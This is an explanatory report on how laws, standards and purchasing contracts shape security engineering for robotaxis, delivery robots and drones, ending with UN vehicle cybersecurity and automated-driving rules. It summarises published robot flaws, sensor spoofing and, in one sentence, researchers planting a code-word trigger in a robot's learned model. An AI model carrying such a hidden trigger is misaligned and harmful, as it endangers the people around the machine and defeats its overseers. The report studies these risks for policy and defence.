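# How regulation, standards and procurement shape security engineering for autonomous systems

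## Autonomous systems, their security, and three ways governments influence it

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them for some period without a person directing each action. Examples include robotaxis, robots that carry medicines along hospital corridors, and drones that inspect power lines. Security engineering is the work of designing, testing and maintaining a system so that it keeps working acceptably when someone attacks it. Governments influence that work mainly by passing binding rules, backing technical standards, and setting conditions in their purchasing contracts.

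Official definitions of autonomy differ mostly in how absent the human has to be. ISO (2021), the international standards body, defines autonomy in its robotics vocabulary as the ability to carry out intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. The United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is more exact, and treats a vehicle as travelling "autonomously" only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. TAS-S (2024), a British research programme on the security of autonomous systems, instead refers to varied levels of human absence.

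The looser wording fits robotaxis better than their marketing might suggest. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven American companies that answered its questions in 2026 rely on remote staff when a car's software cannot handle a situation. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo told the senator that its staff have never driven its cars remotely in on-road operations. Tesla said its staff can take over at up to 10 miles per hour. In both cases, an attacker may try to break into the link between the car and the remote staff.

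### What an attacker can reach

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides autonomous systems into four layers: the sensors and motors; the operating system and internal communications; the algorithms that perceive and plan; and the cloud services, including software updates. Attackers more naturally think in terms of entry points, six of which matter here.

A robotaxi senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. Drones often depend on satellite positioning. An attacker can fool LiDAR by firing laser pulses at it, or satellite positioning by transmitting counterfeit signals ("spoofing"), without breaking into any computer. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why cybersecurity and physical autonomous AI must be governed together* (2026), the jamming, spoofing and hijacking of drones are now documented incidents.

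*Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that the researcher Olivier Laflamme took full control of a Unitree G1 humanoid robot from Bluetooth range, without pairing or a password. The robot accepted setup messages from anyone nearby. Unitree's cloud service would also give any logged-in customer a robot's secret key, even if someone else owned the robot. Unitree added an ownership check before Laflamme published the findings.

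**Cloud control.** Delivery robots made by Pudu Robotics had a similar flaw. BobDaHacker (2025) found in *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* that Pudu's servers checked whether callers were logged in but not whether they were authorized to use the robot. An outsider could send a robot anywhere, even if it was carrying medicine. Pudu has since fixed this.

**The update channel.** Yarbo, which makes robotic lawnmowers, gave every unit the same root password, which gives full access to the machine. When owners changed it, the next update restored the old one, according to Information Age. An attacker with full control of an update channel could do much worse than restore a password, because the channel reaches the whole fleet.

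**Suppliers' components.** Unitree's Go1 robot dog contains a Raspberry Pi, a cheap general-purpose computer. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that attackers could take complete control of the dog through the Pi if the owner hadn't changed the Pi's default login.

Many newer robots choose their actions with a model trained on data, and someone who tampers with the model can hide a trigger in it. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes computer scientists planting such a trigger, which a single code word sets off.

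Very few of these attacks require touching the machine. A group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference has assembled a database of published flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in the group's first analysis, an attacker could exploit 897 of 1,134 assessed flaws over a network or from nearby, and only eight required physical access. These figures partly reflect where researchers like to look, because the database includes only flaws that someone looked for and chose to publish. The law can also extend beyond the machine, as in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which defines a vehicle's "equipment" to include its software and any outside electronics that interact with it.

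### Safety and security

Safety is protection from accidents, and security is protection from attackers. Feng and colleagues point out that Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both, and in a moving machine the two do overlap. A false LiDAR reading can come from an attacker's laser or a stray reflection, and the car may brake in either case.

Security engineering differs from safety engineering. A safety engineer can estimate how often a part fails at random and fit a spare, but an attacker chooses when to act and may disable both the part and the spare by the same method.

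Yarbo's mower shows how a security failure can become a physical one. According to Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026), the security researcher Andreas Makris found he could re-arm the mower remotely after someone had pressed its emergency stop, a standard safety device. He proved his control by having his own mower run him over. When a remote system can override an emergency stop, the protection the stop provides depends on that system's password.

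Not every successful attack on a component will hurt someone. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on sensor attacks and traces how far an error travels through a vehicle's software before it changes what the vehicle does. Suppose an attacker wants a robotaxi to brake hard for a car that isn't there. Faking a moving car at medium range over many successive readings is more practical than faking an obstacle right in front of the robotaxi, because creating one within five metres is difficult against modern LiDAR. The tracking software then accepts the fake car as a real object, the prediction software extends its path until it crosses the robotaxi's own, and the planner brakes. If the cameras detect no car and the system gives their data more weight, the robotaxi does not brake.

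Bad information can also reach a car through the remote-assistance link. Senator Edward J. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies had said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Although this incident was an error rather than an attack, I see no reason to expect cars to respond better to dangerous advice from an intruder.

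### The security engineering cycle

Engineers at a firm making delivery robots for hospitals, for example, would start with a threat model, which describes what someone could attack, how, how easily, and with what harm. The structured version is called a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). One entry might be "an outsider redirects a robot carrying medicine".

From that entry they derive a requirement, for example that only the hospital's accounts may command its robots. The design must then meet that requirement, perhaps by having the server check ownership on every command. Testers verify the design by trying to break it. Logging in as one customer and trying to move another customer's robot would have quickly exposed the Pudu flaw.

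Monitoring after sale covers watching for attacks and listening to people who find flaws. Pudu did poorly at listening. BobDaHacker at first accused the company of ignoring the reports, but withdrew the accusation after a meeting because the early emails had not reached Pudu. The company started on a fix once it saw the report through other channels, and has since set up a dedicated address for reporting flaws.

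Engineers use updates to repair machines already in use, and they add what they have learned to the threat model. Yarbo (2026) published an unusually full account of this stage. The company disabled its remote diagnostic connections and reset the root passwords, then began using updates to give each mower its own credentials, so that compromising one machine would no longer give an attacker access to the rest.

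Law, standards and contracts can each enter at any step, in different forms:

| Step | Law | Standard | Purchase contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Duty to assess risks | A method, such as the TARA in ISO/SAE 21434 for road vehicles | Threats particular to the buyer, such as espionage |
| Requirements | Broad aims, or named features | Testable wording for those aims | Extra features as a condition of sale |
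| Design | Bans on certain suppliers | Accepted techniques, for example for encryption | A software bill of materials (a list of the software components inside) |
| Verification | Approval or assessment before sale | Test methods | The buyer's own acceptance tests |
| Monitoring | Deadlines for reporting attacks | Procedures for handling reported flaws | Duty to notify the buyer |
| Updates | A minimum support period, during which the maker must supply security updates | Methods for delivering updates safely | Years of updates included in the price |

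A standard is normally voluntary until a law or a contract refers to it, and a contract binds only makers who want the sale. The US IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act works through purchasing, covering connected devices that the federal government uses. Malwarebytes notes that the Act does not apply directly to Yarbo, although its requirements fairly closely match what went wrong there.

### Types of rule, and who checks

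A process rule governs how a maker works. United Nations Regulation No. 155, for example, requires vehicle makers to run a cybersecurity management system, meaning organisation-wide procedures for finding, treating and monitoring security risks over a vehicle's life. A product rule governs the product itself, such as a requirement that every new car have an engine immobiliser. An origin rule governs where a product or component comes from, or who controls its supplier. The US Commerce Department adopted such a rule in January 2025 that bars certain connected-vehicle technology from suppliers tied to China or Russia.

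Each approach has a weakness. A maker can satisfy a rule about procedures with excellent paperwork and still ship an insecure robot. A product rule is easier to check, but it fixes one defence in place while attackers move on to other methods. An origin rule doesn't address quality. A server that fails to check ownership is just as open to attack if an approved supplier wrote its software.

Conformity assessment is the check, by the maker or an outside body, that a product meets the rules before sale. Under the European Union's rules for radio equipment, the maker of a wireless delivery robot can carry out the security assessment itself if it fully applies the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise, it must use an outside body. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that, once officially cited, gives products that follow it a legal presumption of compliance. The EN 18031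 series provides the harmonised standards for the security of internet-connected radio equipment.

European countries use type approval, in which a government authority must approve a vehicle design before anyone may register vehicles of that design. Approval under Regulation No. 155 is an example. American makers instead self-certify, declaring that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator can investigate later. For example, Bode (2026), a severe critic of Tesla, reports that the regulator opened an investigation after the company put its Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, on the road without going through the exemption process that its rival Zoox had completed.

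### What "societal benefit" can mean

People who favour a security rule may have different goals. The most obvious is fewer injuries. British ministers must write their safety principles for self-driving vehicles with the aim of making roads safer, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains. Another goal is privacy, since flaws like Yarbo's exposed owners' locations, email addresses and Wi-Fi passwords. Some people want owners and independent workshops to be able to repair products, or want small makers to be able to compete. Others care mainly about national security and worry that a foreign government could use a foreign-made robot to spy.

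These aims conflict. In *無人計程車最大風險是駭客 專家：仍比人類開車安全* (林, 2026), Kara Kockelman, a transport engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, says that well-supported self-driving vehicles might be five or even ten times as safe as human drivers, but that hacking is their biggest risk. If both are true, the attacks prevented by a security rule that delays robotaxis by a year have to be weighed against the additional crashes that the delay causes.

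Repair can also conflict with security. Software locks that accept only the maker's code keep out both intruders and independent mechanics. Yarbo kept its remote diagnostic connection, presumably because its engineers use it to fix machines, but added user authorisation and logging. Malwarebytes objected that owners still could not remove the connection. Origin rules may reduce spying, but they also leave buyers with fewer suppliers. We can therefore judge whether a rule benefits society only after specifying which benefit we mean and for whom.

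### From a rule to a harm prevented

A rule has to reduce real-world harm by changing an engineering decision, which in turn changes a property of the product. For example, when a rule bans shared passwords, a mower maker's engineers decide to give each mower its own credentials. A password stolen from one mower then opens only that mower, so fewer strangers take control of mowers and fewer people get hurt.

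The chain can break at any step. The maker may ignore the rule, or may have planned the change anyway, in which case the rule did not cause it. Engineers may choose a good protection but implement it badly, as when an update restores the old password. The product may also become more secure without reducing harm, because attackers switch to the cloud service or had no interest in attacking lawnmowers in the first place. The effect on harm is the hardest to observe. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) lists 38 flaws in three consumer robots, 16 of them critical, but it assigns its own severity scores and includes some flaws found only by reading code, without a working attack. Most of the cases above also come from researchers who were demonstrating possible harm rather than trying to cause it.

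No single kind of evidence establishes the whole chain from rule to harm. Economic theory predicts how a rule should change a maker's decisions, chiefly where strangers would bear the harm, but provides no measurements. Legal and technical texts establish what the rule is. Purchasing records show what buyers demanded and sometimes what they got. Studies of engineers examine their decisions, but mostly through the engineers' own accounts. Product tests examine the resulting security properties, but a flaw found in a laboratory does not show how often anyone will exploit it. Natural experiments compare products, places or years that a rule covers with those it does not. They can connect the rule directly to harm, though usually without showing which engineering decision was responsible. Sector histories cover the whole chain, but over decades in which much else changed.

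## What economic theory predicts

A competent, honest company can have good commercial reasons to sell an insecure robot. Economists explain this mainly by pointing out that part of the harm from an attack falls on people who had no say in the sale, and that buyers struggle to tell a secure robot from an insecure one.

### Harm to people outside the sale

In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou distinguished what an investment returns to the investor from what it returns to society. The two differ when a seller, while serving a paying customer, also harms other people who cannot make the seller compensate them. Economists now call such harm an externality. Pigou argued that where it exists, self-interest will not make national income as large as it could be, and that certain government interventions may raise it.

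If a hospital's delivery robot is hijacked and breaks a pedestrian's leg, the pedestrian bears the harm, even though the maker decided how secure the robot would be and the hospital decided to buy it.

*Why Information Security is Hard*, by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, applies this reasoning to computers and argues that insecurity comes at least as much from bad incentives as from bad technology. His best example is fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. The comparison does not isolate the effect of liability, because the countries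 differ in more than their burden of proof.

Anderson also cites the economist Hal Varian, who observed that computer owners might happily pay $100 to protect themselves from attack but would hardly pay $1 to stop intruders using their machines to attack Amazon. Owners of robotic lawnmowers would probably make the same choice.

### Buyers who cannot tell

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how a market can fail even when its sales harm no third parties. He shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2001).

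In his model, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But buyers see only the price. If the price is 1, only owners of cars of quality 1 or less will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5. A buyer values that car at 0.75 and won't pay 1 for it. At any price *p*, the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which a buyer values at 3*p*/4, so no car sells.

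A hospital comparing two delivery robots cannot see whether each maker's server checks who owns a robot before obeying a command. It won't pay extra for a robot with that check, so the maker can't recover the cost of adding it. Robots would still sell, because buyers can judge battery life and carrying capacity. Economic theory therefore predicts that robots will do well on features like these but have poor security.

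Akerlof noted that institutions such as guarantees, brand names and professional licences arise to counter the problem. He also warned that they can concentrate power, with harmful effects of their own.

Some security practitioners think Akerlof's model fits their trade badly. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects that Akerlof's sellers know which cars are bad, whereas sellers of security are as ignorant as their customers. An earlier essay, *The Market for Silver Bullets*, compares security with several kinds of market in which information is poor. The objection matters for policy because a duty to disclose robots' weaknesses would help buyers if makers know about them, but otherwise someone has to look for them first. Pudu, whose delivery robots accepted commands from strangers, began a fix only after receiving an outsider's report, which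 fits the objection better than Akerlof's model.

### A fleet of 10,000 robots

An invented example shows how these failures affect a maker's decision. The maker has 10,000 robots in service. Protecting them for a year would cost $40 each, or $400,000 in total, and would cut the chance of an attacker taking over the whole fleet that year from 5% to 1%. A takeover would cause $20 million in losses. The maker would bear $2 million of this in repairs and lost sales, and customers and strangers would bear the other $18 million.

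The protection costs $400,000 and lowers the chance of a takeover by four percentage points. This reduces society's expected losses by 4% of $20 million, or $800,000, which is twice the cost. But it reduces the maker's own expected losses by only 4% of $2 million, or $80,000, so the maker declines the protection.

There are several ways to change that answer:

| Change | Effect on the maker | What it takes |
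|---|---|---|
| Liability | It bears more of the loss | More than $10 million of the $20 million |
| Mandate | Selling unprotected robots becomes costly | An expected penalty, or lost sales, worth over $320,000 |
| Buyers' premium | Customers cover the shortfall | At least $32 a robot |
| Cheaper standard method | Protection costs less | Less than $8 a robot |

These work better together. If a shared standard halves the cost per robot to $20, the maker needs to bear only a little over $5 million of the loss, or collect a premium of $12.

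The premium also shows when better information is enough. Buyers who understood the risk would pay to avoid their own losses but not those of strangers. The protection is worth $32 a robot to them only if it saves them $320,000 a year, so they must bear at least $8 million of the $20 million loss. If more than $12 million falls on pedestrians, even a perfectly accurate security label won't persuade the maker to add the protection.

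A public buyer that buys only part of the fleet may have to cover the whole shortfall. If a government bought 1,000 of the robots and the maker used one design for all customers, the government would have to pay $320 extra per robot unless other customers contributed.

A mandate gives the right result here, but in other cases it can require protection that costs more than it saves. For a fleet of robots whose takeover would cost only $5 million, the same protection would save $200,000 and cost $400,000. The calculation is also sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well. If the protection cut the yearly chance of a takeover to 3% instead of 1%, society would only break even. If one $40 payment bought five years of protection, the maker would break even without any rule, ignoring interest.

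### Liability or regulation

The legal economist Steven Shavell worked out when it is better to make firms pay for harm afterwards and when to tell them what to do beforehand. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), a firm spends *x* on care, and the chance of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises. If an accident would cause harm *h*, society wants the level of care that minimises

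*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

A firm subject only to liability minimises something smaller:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*).

Here *q* is the chance that victims sue, and *y* is the firm's assets, which limit how much it can pay. If some victims never sue, or the harm exceeds the firm's assets, the firm takes too little care.

Regulation avoids this problem, but the regulator knows only how harm varies across the industry, not how much each firm could cause. It therefore sets one standard suited to the average, which is too strict for firms that pose little risk and too lax for the dangerous ones. Regulation works better than liability when suits are unlikely, when firms' assets are small compared with the harm they could cause, or when firms pose similar risks. Liability works better when risks vary widely and each firm knows its own.

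In Shavell's numerical example, harms range from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best uniform standard, used alone, requires firms to spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone does better than that standard if firms have assets of $80,000 and victims sue 90% of the time, but worse if firms have $60,000 and victims sue half the time.

Using both regulation and liability is often best. In the first case, the regulator can lower its standard to $70 because the threat of a lawsuit pushes most firms well above it. In the second case, the standard stays at $86.12 and liability adds nothing.

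Administrative cost also affects the choice between liability and regulation, as Shavell notes in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983). Courts act only after someone is hurt, whereas inspectors must check everyone. Shavell (2012) finds that this gives negligence law an inherent advantage in enforcement cost.

Suppose the law makes the robot fleet's maker liable for the other $18 million. Even a rich maker will buy the protection only if it expects to pay at least 44% of that sum, since $2 million plus 44% of $18 million is about $10 million. A start-up with assets of less than $10 million cannot lose enough to make the protection worthwhile, even if it is certain to be sued.

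Two features of autonomous systems favour regulation. Victims may find it hard to show that an attacker caused a crash, let alone which company's flaw let the attacker in, and a single flaw can affect a whole fleet at once. But a hijacked robotaxi can do far more damage than a hijacked lawnmower, so one standard for all autonomous systems would fit most of them badly.

The maker knows its own design, but a government may know more about who is planning attacks. Shavell extends the model to a risk that only the regulator understands, and finds that regulation is the better option when the danger is much greater than firms believe.

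Economists disagree about whether a firm that meets the standard should still face lawsuits. Shavell's case for using regulation and liability together assumes that it should, because liability moves firms beyond the minimum. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that when society gains more from an innovation than the innovator does, compliance should sometimes rule out liability and in other cases reduce the penalty. Their argument is strongest for robotaxis, if robotaxis prevent many crashes and fear of litigation keeps them off the road, and weaker for robot lawnmowers that share a root password.

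### Ways that rules go wrong

Leverett, Clayton and Anderson (2017), in *Standardisation and Certification of the 'Internet of Things'*, expect a maker that pays for its own security certificate to shop around for the laboratory that will give it "the easiest ride".

Anderson and Fuloria, in *Certification and Evaluation*, describe this happening under the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which government-licensed commercial laboratories evaluate products. In the late 1990s, the British and German governments objected that French proposals for digital tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours, were insecure. The French wrote a specification that suited their industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. Britain then gave way rather than cast doubt on its own licensed laboratories. Anderson and Fuloria knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, however many flaws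 later turned up in products it had evaluated.

Certificates can also attract untrustworthy applicants. Anderson and Fuloria cite Ben Edelman's 2006 finding that websites carrying a well-known trust seal were more than twice as likely to be malicious as websites picked at random. For a dishonest site, buying the seal was cheaper than behaving well. A certificate is informative only if a good maker can get it more cheaply than a bad one.

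Anderson and Fuloria propose revoking the licences of lax laboratories and letting whoever bears the loss drive certification. The oil company Shell, which would suffer if someone sabotaged its plants, agreed to push for one certifier's scheme in its purchasing. A large hospital chain could do the same with robots, but pedestrians don't buy the systems that might injure them, so they can't choose the certifier. Anderson and Fuloria also think regulating certifiers is very likely a bad idea, which leaves little to discipline a laboratory where no powerful buyer is liable.

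Established companies may shape the standard itself. American standards for high-security locks required a lock to resist picking for a set time but ignored "bumping", in which an intruder inserts a cut-down key and taps it with a soft hammer. Anderson and Fuloria say that the vendors had in effect written the standards and tested against threats they could deal with fairly easily. This is an example of what economists call regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules meant to control it to its own advantage.

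Vendors can also use security features to discourage customers from buying competitors' parts. Anderson describes printers that authenticate their toner cartridges and quietly print at lower quality if the cartridge comes from a competitor. A robot maker could use a security rule as an excuse to do the same with batteries.

Anderson and Fuloria would give users a greater role in evaluation. Leverett and colleagues want incentives for stable, verifiable interfaces between components, and point to the European Commission's experience with competition cases against Microsoft. But shutting industry out can create opposition to safety measures. Their longer report, *Standardisation and Certification of Safety, Security and Privacy* (Leverett, Clayton and Anderson, 2017), recounts how General Motors went from the American car industry's greatest proponent of airbags in 1972 to their greatest opponent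 by 1980. According to the history they cite, this happened because the regulator failed to reward innovation and disregarded the industry's concerns.

Firms also redesign products to escape a rule. Some American power plants, for example, removed emergency generators that would have made them subject to security requirements. Leverett and colleagues worried that the EU Product Liability Directive covered a dedicated satellite navigator but not an online map that did the same job. They expected vendors to move safety-critical functions into the cloud to escape liability, and proposed extending the directive to services. The maker of a delivery robot, for instance, could move route planning to its own server.

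Some compliance costs are the same whatever the firm's size. If an assessment costs $200,000, a maker of 10,000 robots pays $20 per robot, and a maker of 500 pays $400. One remedy, which follows from Shavell's model, is to set a lower minimum standard and rely on liability to induce further precautions. But small firms often have few assets, so liability affects them least.

Compulsory insurance might fill that gap. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such insurance tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe how careful a firm is and to weaken them when insurers cannot. It may also shut out firms that have few assets but make worthwhile products. Leverett and colleagues report that insurers cannot afford to test every customer's defences. Unless testing becomes cheaper, compulsory insurance could leave a small robot maker with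 less reason to be careful.

### Who should hold the expertise

Most of these remedies need officials who understand security, but Leverett and colleagues found few such officials in Europe's safety regulators. A typical European regulator of medical devices employed no engineers, and an agency that could afford one would probably hire a safety engineer before a security engineer.

The European Commission had asked them whether Europe needed a single powerful cybersecurity regulator for all sectors, a group of experts inside each existing regulator, or some mixture. They favoured keeping regulation within sectors. A road safety authority can consider vehicles, drivers and speed limits together. Security is mostly about safety in a car but may be mostly about privacy in a fitness monitor, and a general security regulator would have to learn all these industries.

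They proposed a European Safety and Security Engineering Agency to supply the missing knowledge. It would advise existing regulators rather than replace them, develop policy and standards for problems that cross sectors, and collect data on flaws and accidents after products go on sale. It was also meant to counterbalance national security agencies. When British intelligence officials helped redesign smart electricity meters, they concentrated on stopping a foreign power from shutting down the grid and gave little attention to fraud against customers.

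A single regulator would have some advantages. Security engineers are scarce, and one organisation could offer them colleagues and a career. Leverett et al. describe government specialists leaving because they had no prospect of promotion. The same cheap computer may be used in a robot dog, a drone and a hospital cart, and a single regulator could deal with a flaw in it once. A single regulator might also be harder for any one industry to capture.

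Leverett and colleagues say that thorough reform would merge Europe's regulators into fewer, better-funded bodies. They rejected the idea largely on political grounds, because countries that host an agency would normally veto its closure, while a new agency could start small and grow. That is a good reason to expect their plan to be easier to carry out, but it does not show that the plan would produce safer machines. An advisory agency is obviously weak in one respect, because a sector regulator close to its industry can ignore the advice.

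### Predictions to test

If the theory is broadly right, the following should hold:

- Makers will leave out protections that cost more than their own expected losses, and will add them once a law, a contract or a liability rule changes that sum.
- Companies that operate their own fleets and pay for accidents will secure them better than companies that sell similar machines and walk away.
- Security labels will raise prices and improve products where buyers bear most of the harm, and will do little where strangers bear it.
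- Where firms face both a minimum standard and liability, those with substantial assets will exceed the standard and those with few assets will do the minimum.
- Products certified by laboratories that the maker chose and paid will do little better in independent tests than uncertified ones, unless lax laboratories lose their licences.
- After a rule takes effect, some functions will move just outside its scope, and small makers will leave the market faster than large ones.

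## What binding rules require of engineers

The text of a rule is good evidence of what a government demands, but not of whether engineers comply, whether inspectors notice violations, or whether machines become harder to attack.

Road vehicles have much more detailed security rules than robotic mowers or delivery robots, and many of those rules come from a single UN forum in Geneva.

### UN Regulation No. 155

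*UN Regulation No. 155* (UNECE, 2025) covers cars, buses, lorries, trailers and motorcycles that have at least one electronic control unit, a small computer that runs a function such as braking. The vehicle forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes such rules for countries to adopt. Newly registered cars, buses and lorries in the European Union have had to meet the regulation since 7 July 2024, according to *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (Medam, 2026).

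A firm that wants to sell a robotaxi in Europe needs a certificate for its own organisation before it can get approval for the car. To get the certificate, it describes its cybersecurity management system to an approval authority and signs a declaration that the necessary processes exist. The authority checks that the firm has procedures for finding and treating risks, testing vehicles, keeping its risk assessments current and responding to attacks. These procedures must run from development until the last vehicle of the type leaves the road, possibly decades after production ends.

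The certificate lasts at most three years. The authority may check the firm at any time, and must withdraw the certificate if the firm no longer meets the requirements. The firm can then lose its approval for every vehicle type that relied on the certificate, which is a more serious threat to a car maker than most fines.

The firm then applies for approval of the robotaxi itself. Its engineers must identify the critical parts and carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that includes outside systems such as the remote-assistance centre. They must protect the car against the risks they find and test those protections. The authority reads the documents and tests a vehicle. It must refuse approval if the firm ignored threats listed in the Regulation's annex when assessing risks, left an identified risk untreated, or tested too little.

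One weakness is that the authority tests only a sample of the protections, concentrating on risks that the maker's own assessment rates as high. If the maker's engineers wrongly rate the remote-assistance link as low risk, the authority is less likely to test it. A skilled examiner can look beyond the risks rated high, and the Regulation requires authorities to have staff with security skills. But Leverett and colleagues found few such people in Europe's safety regulators in 2017.

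Countries that apply the Regulation recognise each other's approvals, which gives manufacturers a reason to look for a lenient authority. To guard against this, an authority must upload its methods and criteria to a shared database at least 14 days before granting its first approval, and other authorities can comment on them. If they can't agree, a UN working party settles a common interpretation. This process should expose an unusually lax authority, but it will be less effective if all of them are lax in the same way.

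If a vehicle type was first approved before July 2024 and its maker could not have developed it under a certified management system, the maker may instead show that it "adequately considered" security. Some makers still withdrew older models from sale.

### The annex of threats

The annex lists dozens of threats and matches them with mitigations, which vary a great deal in how much they tell an engineer:

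| Threat | Mitigation in the annex | What an examiner can check |
|---|---|---|
| Forged messages, including satellite positioning | Verify that messages are authentic and unaltered | Whether the car rejects a forgery |
| Fabricated software update | Use secure update procedures | Whether the car installs altered software |
| Debug ports or developer passwords left in | Follow best practice and test adequately | Whether a known port or password still works |
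| Malicious messages on the car's internal network | Consider ways to detect them | Whether the maker considered them |
| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Apply security controls to systems with remote access | Very little, if the attacker uses a laser |

Controls on remote access don't stop an attacker from firing laser pulses at a LiDAR sensor, because the attack requires no login. The verification requirement is similarly hard to apply to satellite positioning, because ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no signature for a car to verify. In such cases the maker must find another appropriate mitigation. Elsewhere the annex suggests comparing data from different sources, which would help against both laser attacks and fake GPS signals.

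The annex does not mention trained models. Its closest entry to a trigger hidden in a robot's model covers hardware or software "engineered to enable an attack", for which it again recommends best practice. Makers must also consider any other relevant risk, so engineers who know about poisoned models have to deal with them. An engineer unaware of the risk could work through the whole annex without noticing the omission.

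### Suppliers, monitoring and updates

Regulation No. 155 binds only the vehicle maker. A company that sells LiDAR units or driving software needs no certificate of its own. The vehicle maker must collect and verify security information through its supply chain and show how it manages risks from suppliers, so it passes the requirements on to them in contracts. A large car company can impose such terms fairly easily, but a robotaxi start-up buying chips from one of the world's largest companies may have to accept the supplier's terms.

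After sale, the maker must monitor its vehicles continually and be able to detect attacks from their data and logs, while respecting the privacy of owners and drivers. It must deal with serious flaws within "a reasonable timeframe", which the text does not define. At least once a year, it must report new attacks to the authority and confirm that its protections still work. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate.

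Yearly reporting is slow for an attack on a fleet of robotaxis, although the Regulation calls for more frequent reports "if relevant". Medam notes that medium and large vehicle makers in the EU also have duties under NIS2, a separate law on the security of organisations, with reporting deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and one month after an incident.

These rules depend on the manufacturer still existing. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a German paper on what happens to vehicle safety when a manufacturer ceases operations. Regulation No. 155 places its continuing duties on the manufacturer and has no provision for anyone else to take them over. The problem resembles that of Shavell's firms with few assets, except that here the firm may have disappeared before the attack.

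The companion Regulation No. 156 requires a similar management system for software updates. Medam describes one of its main tools, an auditable register of the software behind each identification number, which lets an authority establish what an approved vehicle should be running. A working paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs treats a retrained driving model as a new version of the system, which the maker must validate and assess again before releasing it as a controlled update. On that view, a regulated car does not learn while it drives, so an attacker on the road cannot influence its training.

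The two Regulations can delay urgent repairs. A manufacturer must notify the authority of any modification that affects a vehicle type's security performance, and the authority may ask for more tests. Checking an update reduces the risk of releasing a bad one, but the existing flaw remains open during the checks.

### The 2026 rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the same UN forum adopted two closely matching rules for automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose member countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that includes the United States, which does not issue approvals. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that twelve parties voted for the global regulation, including the United States, China and the EU, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

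Regulation No. 185 does not bind anyone yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in roughly a month, but the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the Regulation enters into force on adoption, about 30 January 2027 at the earliest. The UN Global Technical Regulation has no direct effect on manufacturers. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, each country is expected to start a process for bringing it into national law, and must give its reasons in writing if it decides it can't.

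Both rules require a safety case and a safety management system, the safety counterpart of the cybersecurity management system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the maker must show that its system is free from unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent and careful human. The maker must also fit a data recorder and report serious events after the vehicles go into service.

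The rules rely more on management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to Japan's representative, quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Officials deliberately avoided a simple driving test. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the draft set no numerical performance requirements. For instance, it required that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and left the maker to show how it would achieve this.

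A safety case can be sound about accidents and still fail against an attacker. A maker might show through simulation, track tests and road trials that its robotaxi stops safely whenever it loses contact with remote staff. But an intruder who impersonates those staff keeps the contact open, so this evidence doesn't cover the attack. The safety case therefore needs the threat analysis done for Regulation No. 155, which a different department may have written.

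Reporting is one area where officials are trying to connect the two sets of rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that would require cyber incident reports to align with Regulation No. 155 wherever a country applies it. Any identified threat to a safety-relevant control unit would be reportable, whereas the earlier draft covered only units that had been compromised. The proposal would also delete a separate entry for manipulation of the automated system's control channel. Perhaps the broader wording covers that case, but a manufacturer could argue that an attack on the channel is not a threat to the unit.

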